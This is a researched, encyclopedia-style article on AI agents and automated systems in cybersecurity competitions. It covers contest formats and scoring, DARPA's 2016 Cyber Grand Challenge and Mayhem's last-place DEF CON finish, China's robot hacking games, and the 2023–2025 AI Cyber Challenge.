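# AI agents against human teams in cybersecurity competitions

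## The kinds of contest and how they are scored

In cybersecurity competitions, teams break into computer systems, defend them, or do both, usually on machines the organisers have set up. The best-known kind is capture the flag (CTF), in which teams score by recovering secret strings of text, called flags, from programs or systems with deliberate weaknesses. The hacker conference DEF CON has hosted one since 1996. Most entrants are students, security professionals or hobbyists, but automated systems have also competed since 2016. The first were programs built specifically to analyse software. More recent ones are agents, which are large language models that run in a loop with tools, such as a command line, and choose their own next step.

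AI agents' scores can vary widely from one contest to another. Anthropic entered its language model, Claude, in several contests in the spring of 2025. In March Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges in an event that Hack The Box, a hacking-training platform, held for AI agents and human teams. In April it solved none in PlaidCTF and none in the qualifying round for the DEF CON contest. All three events used a fixed set of puzzles, so the format cannot explain the gap. Anthropic describes the April events as far more demanding, and the DEF CON qualifier draws some of the best players in the world. Either score is hard to interpret without knowing what the contest asked for, how it awarded points and who else took part.

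Automated systems have entered four kinds of contest: jeopardy, attack-defence, the defence of a network against live attackers, and rankings of people who report flaws in real systems. LegitBS's *News Letter 3*, a primer for newcomers, instead describes two main styles of CTF, while *CTF for education* (Lyu, Dotson and colleagues, 2026) divides events into attack-based, defence-based, jeopardy and game-like.

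### Jeopardy contests

In the jeopardy format, the organisers publish a board of separate puzzles, which teams may solve in almost any order. Each puzzle consists of files to download, a remote server to probe, or both. No opponent defends the puzzles, and no team can disturb another's work. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found that this is now the usual format.

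Most boards draw on the same few categories. In web challenges, the player looks for a flaw in a website that exposes data it should protect. In cryptography, the player breaks a badly designed or badly used cipher. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Binary exploitation, or "pwn", means finding input that makes a running program misbehave and give up control or data. Forensics challenges hide the flag in evidence such as a damaged file, a disk image or a recording of network traffic. Organisers often add a miscellaneous category. According to Janse van Rensburg and Baker, harder events concentrate on binary exploitation, web and reverse engineering because these come closest to real attacks, while beginners' events leave more room for games. PlaidCTF, where Claude scored nothing, included puzzles in all three.

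A correct flag earns points. Organisers may fix a challenge's value in advance or let it fall as more teams solve the challenge. In SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula*, for a 2026 event, each challenge starts at 500 points and loses 10 for every additional solve until it reaches 100, after 40 additional solves. Many contests give every team that solved a challenge its final value, regardless of when they solved it, so the number of solves serves as a measure of difficulty. Under that rule, and with SHEcurity CTF's values, thirty challenges that most of the field can solve would bring a team 3,000 points, and seven that nobody else can solve would bring 3,500. Some contests also give a bonus for the first solve.

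A team's score is the sum of the points it earns, so a wrong answer normally costs it nothing, and it falls behind only by being slow or getting stuck. The format rewards speed and broad knowledge of techniques, applied to a target that doesn't change during the contest.

In an invented cryptography challenge called "Night Shift", competitors must recover a note that a clerk in Vancouver encrypted on the evening of 3 May. Along with this description, they get the encrypted note and the short program that the clerk used. Under the contest's rules, every flag begins with the word DEMO and an opening brace.

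The agent first reads the program and finds that the key comes from the computer's clock, in whole seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 3 May allows only 86,400 keys, few enough to try them all. The agent writes a script that tries each key and prints a result only if the decrypted text begins with DEMO. The first run prints nothing. The agent then checks its assumptions against the program and notices that the clock keeps universal time, so an evening in Vancouver on 3 May is already 4 May. It changes the date, runs the script again and gets one line, DEMO{last_ferry_home}. The line has the right form, so the agent submits it, and the scoring server confirms the solve. A hard challenge may require a chain of such discoveries, and a single wrong assumption can waste hours.

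A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes the model's commands to the command line, returns the output, stores its notes and submits the flag. Small choices in the harness matter. If the script had printed all 86,400 failed attempts, the output could have filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once, and crowded out the task. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes harnesses ranging from thin wrappers that relay commands and results to systems with many tools and several models.

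In picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, Anthropic found that Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher typed the challenges into an ordinary chat window. Claude did far better when it had access to Kali Linux, an operating system for security work. The comparison is loose because the remaining challenges also changed as the contest went on.

### Attack-defence contests

In the attack-defence format, each team runs its own copy of the same services, such as a web or mail server, in which the organisers have planted vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can abuse). A team that finds a vulnerability can write an exploit, an input or program that abuses the flaw, to steal flags from the other teams. It can also write a patch, a change that removes the flaw from its own copy. The format is rarer in public events because it is harder to run, but it is still used. CTFtime (2025),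 a calendar of contests, lists 140 teams for FAUST CTF, a nine-hour online event in September 2025.

Play is divided into short scoring rounds. The organisers replace the flags in every round, so an exploit has to keep working to keep earning points. A team's score suffers when other teams steal its flags and, in most contests, when its own services stop working. LegitBS explains that without the second rule, a team could defend itself perfectly by switching everything off. The organisers therefore send each service ordinary requests at intervals and check that it answers them properly.

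Scoring weights differ between events. In the 2018 DEF CON final, attack counted for 40% of the score, defence for 40%, and a separate competition for the best solution to a shared problem for 20% (Order of the Overflow, *A New Order for a New Era*). Uptime earned no points because the organisers ran the machines themselves and refused any patch that broke a service.

Attack-defense contests reward teams that can divide their attention and react to opponents, which involves tactics that don't arise in jeopardy contests. Teams record network traffic, copy attacks used against them and use them against other teams. A team may even hold back a good exploit so that nobody can learn from it.

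*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the definition of success matters. It describes 23 fifteen-minute matches between AI agents on Hack The Box. Each side had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. A side could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its service available. Twelve matches were draws, mostly because neither side captured a flag or broke its own service. Of the eleven wins, only three came from captured flags, and the other eight went to the side that had kept its service running better.

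Across the 46 team entries, 54.3% of the defending agents patched at least one flaw, while 28.3% of the attacking agents gained a first foothold in the opponent's system. The apparent advantage for defence depends on how success is defined. Only 23.9% of defenders patched a flaw and kept the service fully available, and only 15.2% did so without any intrusion. Under these stricter measures, the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant, though there were too few matches to conclude that the two are equally easy. The 15.2% figure also depends on the attackers, since a defender received credit when the opposing agent failed to find a way in.

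### Defending a network against a live red team

In a third kind of contest, teams only defend. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), a contest for student teams in the United States, a blue team of up to eight students runs and defends a business network while a red team of professional penetration testers tries to break into it. Under the national rules for the 2026 season, NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), teams earn points for keeping required services up and for completing injects, which are business tasks such as writing a report. They lose points for service failures, successful intrusions and reliance on the organisers' recovery services. A blue team that attacks any system outside its own network faces immediate disqualification.

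The weighting of these parts varies by region. NECCDL, one regional organiser, weights services and injects equally and deducts up to half of the possible total for red-team successes. Whatever the weighting, a technically strong team that ignores its paperwork will do badly.

In a defensive contest, a team spends eight hours or more securing unfamiliar machines, noticing intrusions, repairing the damage and answering people playing its managers. It has no flag to find, and its work is not finished until the contest ends. The format therefore rewards persistence and good priorities, and Anthropic says persistence is where a model's limited memory hurts it most. The red team members are people who can study a defender's habits and change their approach.

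### Bug-bounty rankings

A bug bounty is a scheme that pays or ranks outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities in an organisation's real systems. Nobody has planted these flaws or knows in advance how many there are. HackerOne, which runs such schemes for its customers, ranks participants by a running score. Under its *Reputation* rules, everyone starts at 100 points. A report that the customer accepts as valid earns 7 points, and a payment adds between 10 and 50 more, depending on how it compares with the average payment in that customer's programme. A duplicate of someone else's finding may earn 2 points, earn nothing or lose 5. A report without a valid, reproducible issue loses 5 points, and spam loses 10.

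These rules reward finding flaws that are new, real and serious, and convincing a stranger that they are. They also reward filing many reports, because one accepted report with an above-average payment will usually bring at least 32 points, enough to outweigh six invalid ones. This benefits a system that can examine many targets at once, although HackerOne limits how many reports participants may file once their score drops.

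HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* partly corrects for volume by multiplying recent reputation by two percentile ranks, one for "signal", which invalid reports lower, and one for "impact". HackerOne's *Leaderboards* page lists further rankings by country, type of target and type of flaw, with separate views for individuals and collectives. A claim to first place therefore needs to include the name of the list and the period. Participants also choose their own targets and hours, so two participants with equal scores may have done quite different work.

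### Autonomous entries and AI-augmented teams

In all four kinds of contest, the score does not show how much of the work a machine did. In an autonomous entry, people start the system but do not help it solve the tasks. An AI-augmented team is a human team that directs, checks or corrects one or more agents during the contest.

Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe a student competition they organised in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*. In the autonomous category, people could start, stop and watch an agent but not edit its prompts or type commands while it worked. No one can tell from a correct flag whether a person or the agent found it, so teams had to submit complete logs. They received no points for a challenge if the log jumped to the answer without the steps in between.

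Other organisers and entrants apply looser standards. Anthropic notes that its staff could try new prompts during a contest, which Xi and colleagues' rule would forbid while a challenge was in progress. The degree of autonomy can also change within a single event. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study with 41 participants in one CTF, found that teams handed more of the work to the AI as the contest went on. Autonomy in this sense covers only solving the challenges. In the most advanced track of Xi and colleagues' competition, people had three months to build and refine their agents.

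### Why researchers use contests

Researchers often test agents outside contests, on fixed benchmarks such as Cybench or NYU CTF Bench. These package challenges from past events so that anyone can run a model on them repeatedly. The share of challenges solved, called the solve rate, is easy to compare between models. The drawback is that players publish their solutions after an event, so a model may have seen them in its training data.

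A new contest largely removes that problem, since the answers are not yet public, though the techniques behind them may be familiar. It also supplies a human baseline, because people attempt the same tasks under the same rules. That baseline depends on which teams are counted. Of the 10,460 teams in picoCTF 2025, only 6,533 solved at least one challenge, so an entrant ranks in a higher percentile among all teams than among those that solved something. The time limit also helps, since developers cannot retrain a model in a few days. However, researchers cannot rerun a contest, so the result includes the effects of a late start or a broken tool.

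Contests may also draw out abilities that laboratory tests miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations can understate risk when testers fail to bring out a model's full capability. It mentions outside groups that reportedly used better harnesses to get more from some models than pre-deployment tests had shown. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) propose addressing this problem with prize contests open to any team with an agent, so that many builders compete to get the most out of the available models.

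## The Cyber Grand Challenge and Mayhem's match against human teams, 2016

In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven computer systems played capture the flag against one another on stage while their builders watched. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, had launched the contest in 2013. The audience numbered 5,000, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The winning system, Mayhem, entered the DEF CON contest the next day and finished last, behind 14 human teams. The systems in both events used program analysis rather than language models. Program analysis works out what software can do by running it on many inputs or by reasoning about its instructions.

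### A contest without people

DARPA wanted what it called cyber reasoning systems, which could find vulnerabilities in software they had never seen, prove that an attacker could exploit them, and patch them, all without human help. The budget was $55 million, according to Communications of the ACM. The top three teams in the final received $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, according to DARPA (2016).

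More than 100 teams showed an interest in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS), the organisers of the DEF CON contest, counted 28 in the qualifying round on 3 June 2015 (*2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*, 2016). Each system had 24 hours to analyse 131 new programs, and any input that crashed a program counted as proof of a flaw. People could restart their systems but could not act on anything they learned about the programs. The seven highest scorers reached the final.

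Teams had to defend programs as well as attack them to qualify for the final. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes how Shellphish, a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built the first version of its entry in two and a half weeks. The system crashed 42 of the programs and prevented crashes in 49, which won the group a place in the final and $750,000. Another team crashed more programs than most other teams but missed the final because its patches performed poorly.

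DARPA also built a simplified operating system for the contest, called DECREE. Programs use system calls to ask an operating system for services such as memory and network messages, and some methods of analysis need a hand-written model of each call. Linux has more than 300 calls. DECREE had seven, which let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait, claim memory, release memory and obtain random numbers. Programs could not open files, and they always behaved the same way given the same starting conditions and input. These simplifications saved the teams much tedious work but made the task easier than analysing real software. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the contest to DARPA's first race for driverless cars, which was held in a desert and produced prototypes that would have struggled in a city.

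For the final, DARPA gave every team 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores. An air gap separated the machines from the outside world, and a robot arm carried discs of results across it. The game ran for 96 rounds and lasted a little over nine hours, according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The organisers introduced 82 services, with no more than 15 in play at once, and all seven systems defended identical copies of them. The systems sent their patches and exploits to the referees, who ran them. Each system could also download and study its rivals' patches.

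### How a cyber reasoning system worked

A cyber reasoning system usually began by looking for inputs that made a service crash. One way is fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly on slightly altered inputs. Mechanical Phish, Shellphish's entry, used an open-source fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop, which keeps any input that reaches a new part of the program and alters it further. A fuzzer can start without a description of the input a program takes, but it has trouble when the program checks for one exact value.

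Suppose a program reads a 32-bit whole number, multiplies it by 3, adds 7, and enters a faulty routine only if the result is 3,001. A random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of reaching that routine. Symbolic execution, the other main method, treats the number as an unknown, x, and follows the program's instructions while recording the condition attached to each branch. Here the condition is 3x + 7 = 3,001, and solving it gives x = 998.

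In symbolic execution, every branch can double the number of paths to follow, so thirty branches in a row may produce more than a billion. Mayhem grew out of a research system at Carnegie Mellon University, which Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues described in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*. One of the two main problems they set out to solve was keeping track of these paths without running out of memory. Mechanical Phish combined symbolic execution with fuzzing, which quickly explores the code that is easy to reach. Symbolic execution can then find inputs that pass the checks where fuzzing gets stuck.

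A crash shows that a program has a fault, but an attacker may not be able to exploit it. In the final, a system therefore had to turn the crash into one of two kinds of working exploit. The first kind made the service crash with particular values in two of the processor's registers, which showed that the system could take control of the program. The second made the service reveal four bytes from a protected area of memory, which stood in for stealing a secret. Mechanical Phish did this in a separate step, using crashes from its fuzzer.

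The system also had to patch flaws in compiled programs, without the source code and without disturbing anything else. When Mechanical Phish had located a flaw, it could write a targeted patch. Otherwise it could add general protections that made many kinds of attack harder.

DARPA's organisers preferred targeted patches, so they deducted points for extra memory and processing time, which general protections tend to need. This only partly worked, because they had padded the small test programs with an unused PDF file and code that read through it, and teams discovered during testing that their systems could remove this padding. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who designed the scoring, report in *House Rules* that the savings let teams add general protections with little penalty.

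### When a patch costs more than it saves

Once a system had a patch, it still had to decide whether to use it. The decision turned on the scoring formula, which DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gives as availability times security times evaluation. In the final, DARPA also multiplied the result by 100, so the score for one service in one round was:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

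Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores. One was based on how many of the organisers' tests the service passed, and the other on how much more memory, time and disk space it used than the original. The first 5% of extra use carried no penalty. Security was 2 if no rival had successfully attacked the service in that round and 1 if any had. Evaluation, which measured attack, started at 1 and rose by a sixth for each of the six rivals the system exploited through the same service, up to 2. A perfect round on one service was therefore worth 400 points.

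A service's availability score was multiplied by its other scores, so a service that didn't work earned nothing, however secure it was. Patching a service also took it offline for one round while rivals inspected the new version, so it earned nothing in that round.

In this example, a service stays in play for ten rounds. A team has no exploit for it, but at the start it installs a patch that stops every attack.

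| | No patch | Patch, availability 1 | Patch, availability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival ever attacks successfully | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,620 |
| A rival attacks successfully in every round | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,620 |

If nobody finds the flaw, an unpatched service earns 200 points in each of the ten rounds, or 2,000 in total. A flawless patch lowers that total by 200 because the service is down for one round. If the patch also slows the service enough to reduce availability to 0.9, the service earns 180 points in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of 1,620. That is 380 fewer than without the patch, so patching raises the score only if rivals would otherwise have exploited the flaw in at least four of the ten rounds. If the patch cuts availability to 0.5, the service earns 900 points in total, which is less than it would have earned if left unpatched and successfully attacked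 in every round.

Good attackers lost even more points from downtime. A system exploiting all six rivals through a service lost up to 400 points, because a zero for availability also erased its attack bonus.

The best policy was to patch just before a successful attack, but no system could know when that would be. In *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* (Vamosi), a podcast from ForAllSecure, the Pittsburgh company that entered Mayhem, team captain Alex Rebert explains that the team assumed others would also find any bug Mayhem found within seconds, so Mayhem patched those bugs. The team also tried to lure rivals into bad decisions. When Mayhem could crash a service but not exploit it, it sent the crashing input anyway, because the team hoped the other system would take the service down to patch it.

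Rivals successfully attacked only 20 of the 82 services, and Price and colleagues concluded that systems would have scored higher if they had patched only after an attack succeeded. Instead, one system replaced all but three of its services, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them. Another left a broken replacement in place despite reports that it had zero availability, because its builders had removed, at the last minute, the code that handled such reports.

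The teams had little chance to learn the rules of this trade-off because DARPA kept the exact performance penalty secret to stop anyone from designing a system around it. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues argue that this secrecy made sense for human players, who can adapt during a game, but left the machines without the information they needed to evaluate their own patches.

### The final and Mayhem's failure

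Mayhem won the Cyber Grand Challenge by about 8,000 points. The scores below come from the round-by-round data that DARPA released, as compiled in *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), which also calculates what an entry that did nothing would have earned.

| Place | System | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| 2 | Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 |
| – | An idle entry (estimate by fuzyll) | – | 258,500 |
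| 3 | Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
| 4 | Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 |
| 5 | Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| 6 | Jima | CSDS | 246,437 |
| 7 | Crspy | disekt | 236,248 |

An idle entry would have taken third place and $750,000 because the rules changed after the qualifying round. In that round, the organisers tested every entry with their own attacks, so an unpatched program scored zero. In the final, only attacks by rivals counted, and most services were never successfully attacked. The estimate may be somewhat high, since fuzyll could not rule out that some exploits that failed against every patched rival would have worked on an idle one. Even so, five of the seven systems probably lost more through downtime and faulty patches than they gained through attack and defence.

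Most of the flaws that the machines exploited were also of a familiar type. Stortz (2017), in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap*, quotes a summary by Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, who counted mainly stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a temporary storage area. But in at least five of the 20 services, the machines found flaws that the services' authors had not planted. One machine also exploited a version of a well-known flaw in the mail program Sendmail, which researchers had studied because automated tools kept missing it.

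Mayhem's score came largely from the early rounds. According to fuzyll's figures, it was 11,701 points ahead of an idle entry after round 29 and finished 11,542 ahead. From round 38 onwards, it did not beat the idle entry in any round.

Something had gone wrong with Mayhem, though exactly when is uncertain. It was designed to send an exploit, real or fake, to every rival in every round. Its builders saw from the network data that it had stopped, and they complained in round 67. The referees' notes in DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016) show that Mayhem was still sending exploits, but for services that had already left the game, including one the organisers had withdrawn in round 51. They also show that the referees paused play for about twenty minutes in round 71, tested their own equipment and found no fault in it.

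ForAllSecure asked for a reboot. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, agreed to allow it only if every other team consented, and the vote failed. Mayhem submitted a valid exploit again in round 95, the last of the game. One of its builders, named only as Tyler in the podcast, thought the system had been lucky that a service had stayed in play long enough for its late submission to count.

The builders never established the cause. Their best guess was that data arrived faster than Mayhem could process it, so it fell further and further behind. They had little chance to discover this in advance because DARPA's practice sessions lasted only about 30 minutes, or five rounds, and came without warning. Mayhem kept its lead partly because it had stopped patching, as Rebert says in the podcast. Few attacks were succeeding, so its original services stayed up and kept earning points.

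### The match at DEF CON

The DEF CON organisers had agreed to let the winner play in their own contest, which ran for about 48 hours from 5 August. "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking," Walker said in DARPA's announcement.

To make the match possible, Legitimate Business Syndicate changed the competition format for all teams. In earlier years, teams had run services on a server they controlled. In 2016 every challenge was a DECREE program, and teams uploaded their patches and exploits to a scoring system that used the same interface as DARPA's. The patches were public, so any team could study or copy them. Human players got a version of the interface they could use by hand. They also had to learn DECREE, an unfamiliar operating system, although the organisers had announced the change a year earlier and had put DECREE challenges in the qualifying round. Plaid Parliament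 of Pwning (PPP), a team with close ties to ForAllSecure, prepared by writing analysis tools and a small fuzzer.

PPP won with 113,555 points. Mayhem came last, in 15th place, with 72,047 points, 1,321 behind the team in 14th and 1,946 behind the team in 13th. Cary (2021) writes in *Robot Hacking Games*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that Mayhem led two human teams during the first ten hours before they overtook it. The organisers said that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times.

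Mayhem's builders blame the result partly on a fault in the data. In both contests, the organisers gave each team a record of the network traffic reaching its services, including rivals' attacks. At DEF CON, the sender and receiver labels were swapped. Tyler, who captained PPP in this match, recalls in a second ForAllSecure podcast that his teammates noticed the mistake and mentally reversed the labels (Vamosi, *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*). Mayhem could not interpret the traffic until Rebert spent a night during the contest correcting its software, after which it found a few more crashes.

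The fault arose because the two contests ran on different software. DARPA was so worried about leaks that it had the DEF CON organisers write their own version, and nobody had a proper chance to test it with Mayhem. The organisers also made a mistake that affected every team. They had told some teams that they would rerun successful exploits in later rounds, but they didn't, and they had to recalculate the scores after the event. The published scores include that correction.

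These problems could easily have lowered Mayhem's rank by a place or two, given how close the bottom three were. They are much less likely to explain the gap of more than 41,000 points between Mayhem and PPP. The challenges also differed from those in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which had offered many of easy or medium difficulty. Tyler remembers a dozen or fewer at DEF CON, all very hard. The ability to examine dozens of programs in parallel helps a machine little when there are only a few and each takes a person many hours. Mayhem's early lead and later decline fit this explanation, although a machine that could not read the traffic would also have fallen behind as other teams learned from one another.

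Whether the swapped labels were unfair is also debatable. Every team received the same faulty data, and the human players adapted to it during the game. Noticing that the rules differ from the documentation is part of a hacker's skill, but it has little to do with finding vulnerabilities, the task Mayhem's builders designed it for. Ned, another member of both teams, says in the podcast that he still doesn't know how Mayhem would have done under equal conditions.

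The match was in some respects easier for Mayhem than an ordinary DEF CON contest, because the organisers had restricted the whole game to the one kind of program it could analyse and allowed people to help run it. Rebert's overnight repair means Mayhem was not fully autonomous in the sense used for later contests, although LegitBS called it the first autonomous system to play at DEF CON.

Mayhem scored 63% of PPP's total, but that figure may also overstate how well it played. If the organisers kept DARPA's scoring formula along with its format, a team earned a good part of its points just by leaving its services running. It is unknown how well an idle entry would have done at DEF CON.

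The best evidence of Mayhem's skill comes from its opponents. PPP's players found a flaw that let them write a single zero byte in the wrong place. They could use it to crash the service but thought a full exploit would be too much trouble to build. Mayhem built one in several stages and used it against them. PPP and other teams also copied some of Mayhem's patches. Human teams sometimes hid back doors in their patches to catch copiers, but PPP's players knew that Mayhem would not. These accounts come from people connected with ForAllSecure or PPP, in a podcast that ForAllSecure published, but they also describe Mayhem's failures.

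Shellphish also entered the match as a human team, with its machine from the final. It finished 10th, about 6,000 points ahead of Mayhem. Rebert points out that a result like this cannot show whether the people or the machine did well.

### Automated hacking contests after 2016

DARPA did not plan a second Cyber Grand Challenge. According to Cary, it moved the research into separate programmes, including one on patching and one on people and computers looking for flaws together. ForAllSecure won a contract to use Mayhem on US military systems, and other finalists sold their technology to security companies. By 2021, organisations were mostly using parts of these systems separately, especially to find flaws. They did not yet trust machines to patch software unsupervised, and most exploits still needed human work.

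China adopted the contest format. Xu Guibao, an official at a government think tank, compared Mayhem's brief lead over human teams to the victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, over the champion Lee Sedol earlier in 2016. Cary considers the comparison exaggerated, but Xu was influential, and in 2017 he called for China to speed up work on automated attack and defence.

The first Robot Hacking Game took place in Wuhan later that year, with 22 teams. It tested the same abilities as DARPA's contest, and the teams decorated their server racks the same way. Three teams came from abroad, including one of DARPA's finalists. The National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military academy, won. Cary counted at least seven such competitions by 2021, or at least a dozen including preliminary rounds. The later ones admitted only Chinese teams.

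The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, helped supervise the first three competitions. Military bodies later took a larger part, and in 2021 a laboratory under the army's weapons development department ran one. Cary infers from who organised the events that the army wants to recruit people and acquire tools. There is little public evidence about how well the systems performed. Schneier (2022), in *Robot Hacking Games*, adds that the rules seem to vary and that few details have reached the West. Outsiders can't recalculate the scores because there is no published record like DARPA's.

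The 2021 competition also tried a mixed format, in which teams of two people and one automated system played capture the flag against each other. DARPA returned to fully automated contests in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge, this time with language models among the tools.

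## The AI Cyber Challenge: finding and repairing flaws without human help, 2023 to 2025

No human team competed in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), so it could not rank machines against people. It was the largest contest so far for systems that defend software on their own, and it used real open-source code, whereas the 2016 contest used programs written for a simplified operating system. Trail of Bits (2025), the New York security company that came second, says the rules "strictly prohibited" human interaction.

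DARPA announced the contest in August 2023 and ran it with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final and received $2 million each. The scored round began on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on 8 August.

### Finding, proving and patching

The organisers copied the code of well-known projects, such as the file-transfer program curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted flaws in it, most of them modelled on past flaws. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 48 scored challenges with 63 planted flaws, drawn from 24 projects in the programming languages C and Java. Their study is the most detailed account of the final, but it isn't independent, because its authors include members of three finalist teams and of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest.

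In 16 challenges a flaw could be anywhere in the code, and the systems had 12 hours. In the other 32, they received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change had introduced.

To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program crash, hang or fail in another detectable way. Unlike in 2016, it did not have to turn the crash into a working exploit, and it could read the source code. A patch had to remove the flaw and leave the program's normal functions intact. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs that all seven teams had submitted, and reviewers checked the patches by hand after the round.

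A proof earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, and both values fell to half by the deadline. A system could earn up to 1 point by judging whether a report from an automated code checker described a real flaw. It could also "bundle" submissions that concerned the same flaw, for up to 7 points if the links were right and a loss of up to 7 if they were wrong. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report, give the formula for each challenge:

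score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + report judgements + bundles)

The multiplier penalized wrong submissions only lightly. A system with 10% of its submissions wrong lost almost none of its score, one with 50% wrong lost 6%, and one with 60% wrong lost 13%. These losses match the share of wrong submissions raised to the fourth power (0.5⁴ is about 0.06). A system that proved and patched a flaw immediately earned 8 points, not counting any bundle, and kept 7.5 if half its submissions on that challenge were wrong. A system that made no mistakes but waited until the deadline earned only 4.

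Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and unspent money earned no points. The organisers held three unscored rounds between April and June 2025 so that teams could test their systems under realistic conditions, which Mayhem's builders had barely been able to do.

### How the three winners used language models

All seven systems ran fuzzers, and all seven used language models to write patches. They differed mainly in how they looked for flaws.

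Team Atlanta, which brought together Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, built Atlantis to combine different methods so that each could make up for the others' weaknesses. It had one bug-finding system for C, one for Java and one for both. According to Team Atlanta, the C system relied heavily on modifying programs as it compiled them and used language models only to help create and alter inputs. The system for both languages avoided such modification, which can fail on unusual projects, and made more use of language models, alongside fuzzing and symbolic execution. It produced 71% of the proofs that passed the contest's first checks, although the logs behind that figure are incomplete. Atlantis then had eight different agents try to write a patch, stopping when one succeeded.

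Team leader Taesoo Kim told a reporter that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go" (The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025)).

Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, followed fixed sequences of steps and used language models only where older tools were inadequate. The models wrote short programs that generated plausible inputs, such as well-formed database queries, and the fuzzer then altered these inputs. For patching, one agent diagnosed the cause of the flaw, another chose a fix, a third wrote the code and a fourth examined failed attempts.

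Theori, a US and South Korean company, made language models the main tool in RoboDuck. Some of its members had worked on Mayhem. According to Theori (2025), the system first collected possible flaws, partly from language models reading the code and partly from Infer, a program that checks code without running it. About 99.9% of Infer's warnings were false, so a language model rated each report for about a tenth of a cent, and an agent examined the most promising fifth for about 50 cents each. Rating 10,000 reports would cost $10 and examining the top fifth would cost $1,000, so Theori also set a spending limit for each challenge. Another agent then wrote an input to trigger the flaw and ran it. RoboDuck could do all this without fuzzing, but it kept fuzzers as a backup. They sometimes built on an agent's unfinished attempts and crashed the program before the agent did.

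Spending gives a different impression of how much each team relied on language models. Trail of Bits deliberately used cheaper models in Buttercup, yet it spent more on models ($21,100) than on computing ($18,500). Theori spent $11,500 on models and $20,300 on computing, and Team Atlanta spent $29,400 on models and $73,900 on computing.

The teams also took different risks with their patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), written from interviews before the code was public, reports that Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits patched only flaws they had proved, while Theori allowed itself up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a proof.

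### The final

The table gives the official scores, with counts worked out from the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report. The counts leave out duplicates.

| Place | Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| 3 | Theori | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
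| 4 | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| 5 | Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| 7 | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

Theori lost 16.3 points to the accuracy multiplier and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so it would have placed second without its wrong submissions. 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mostly on conventional fuzzing, proved almost as many flaws as the winner but finished sixth, largely because a bug in its software kept it from submitting patches properly.

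Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. One Wireshark challenge in the third of the final's seven phases needed about a terabyte of disk space. Buttercup scored little after the third phase and RoboDuck scored little after the fourth, probably because their disks had filled up. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory on its central machine and never recovered. As with Mayhem in 2016, the builders could not step in to fix these faults. Atlantis scored in every phase, although it failed without warning on all the challenges from one Java project.

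Together, the systems analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and patched 11, all of them in Java programs.

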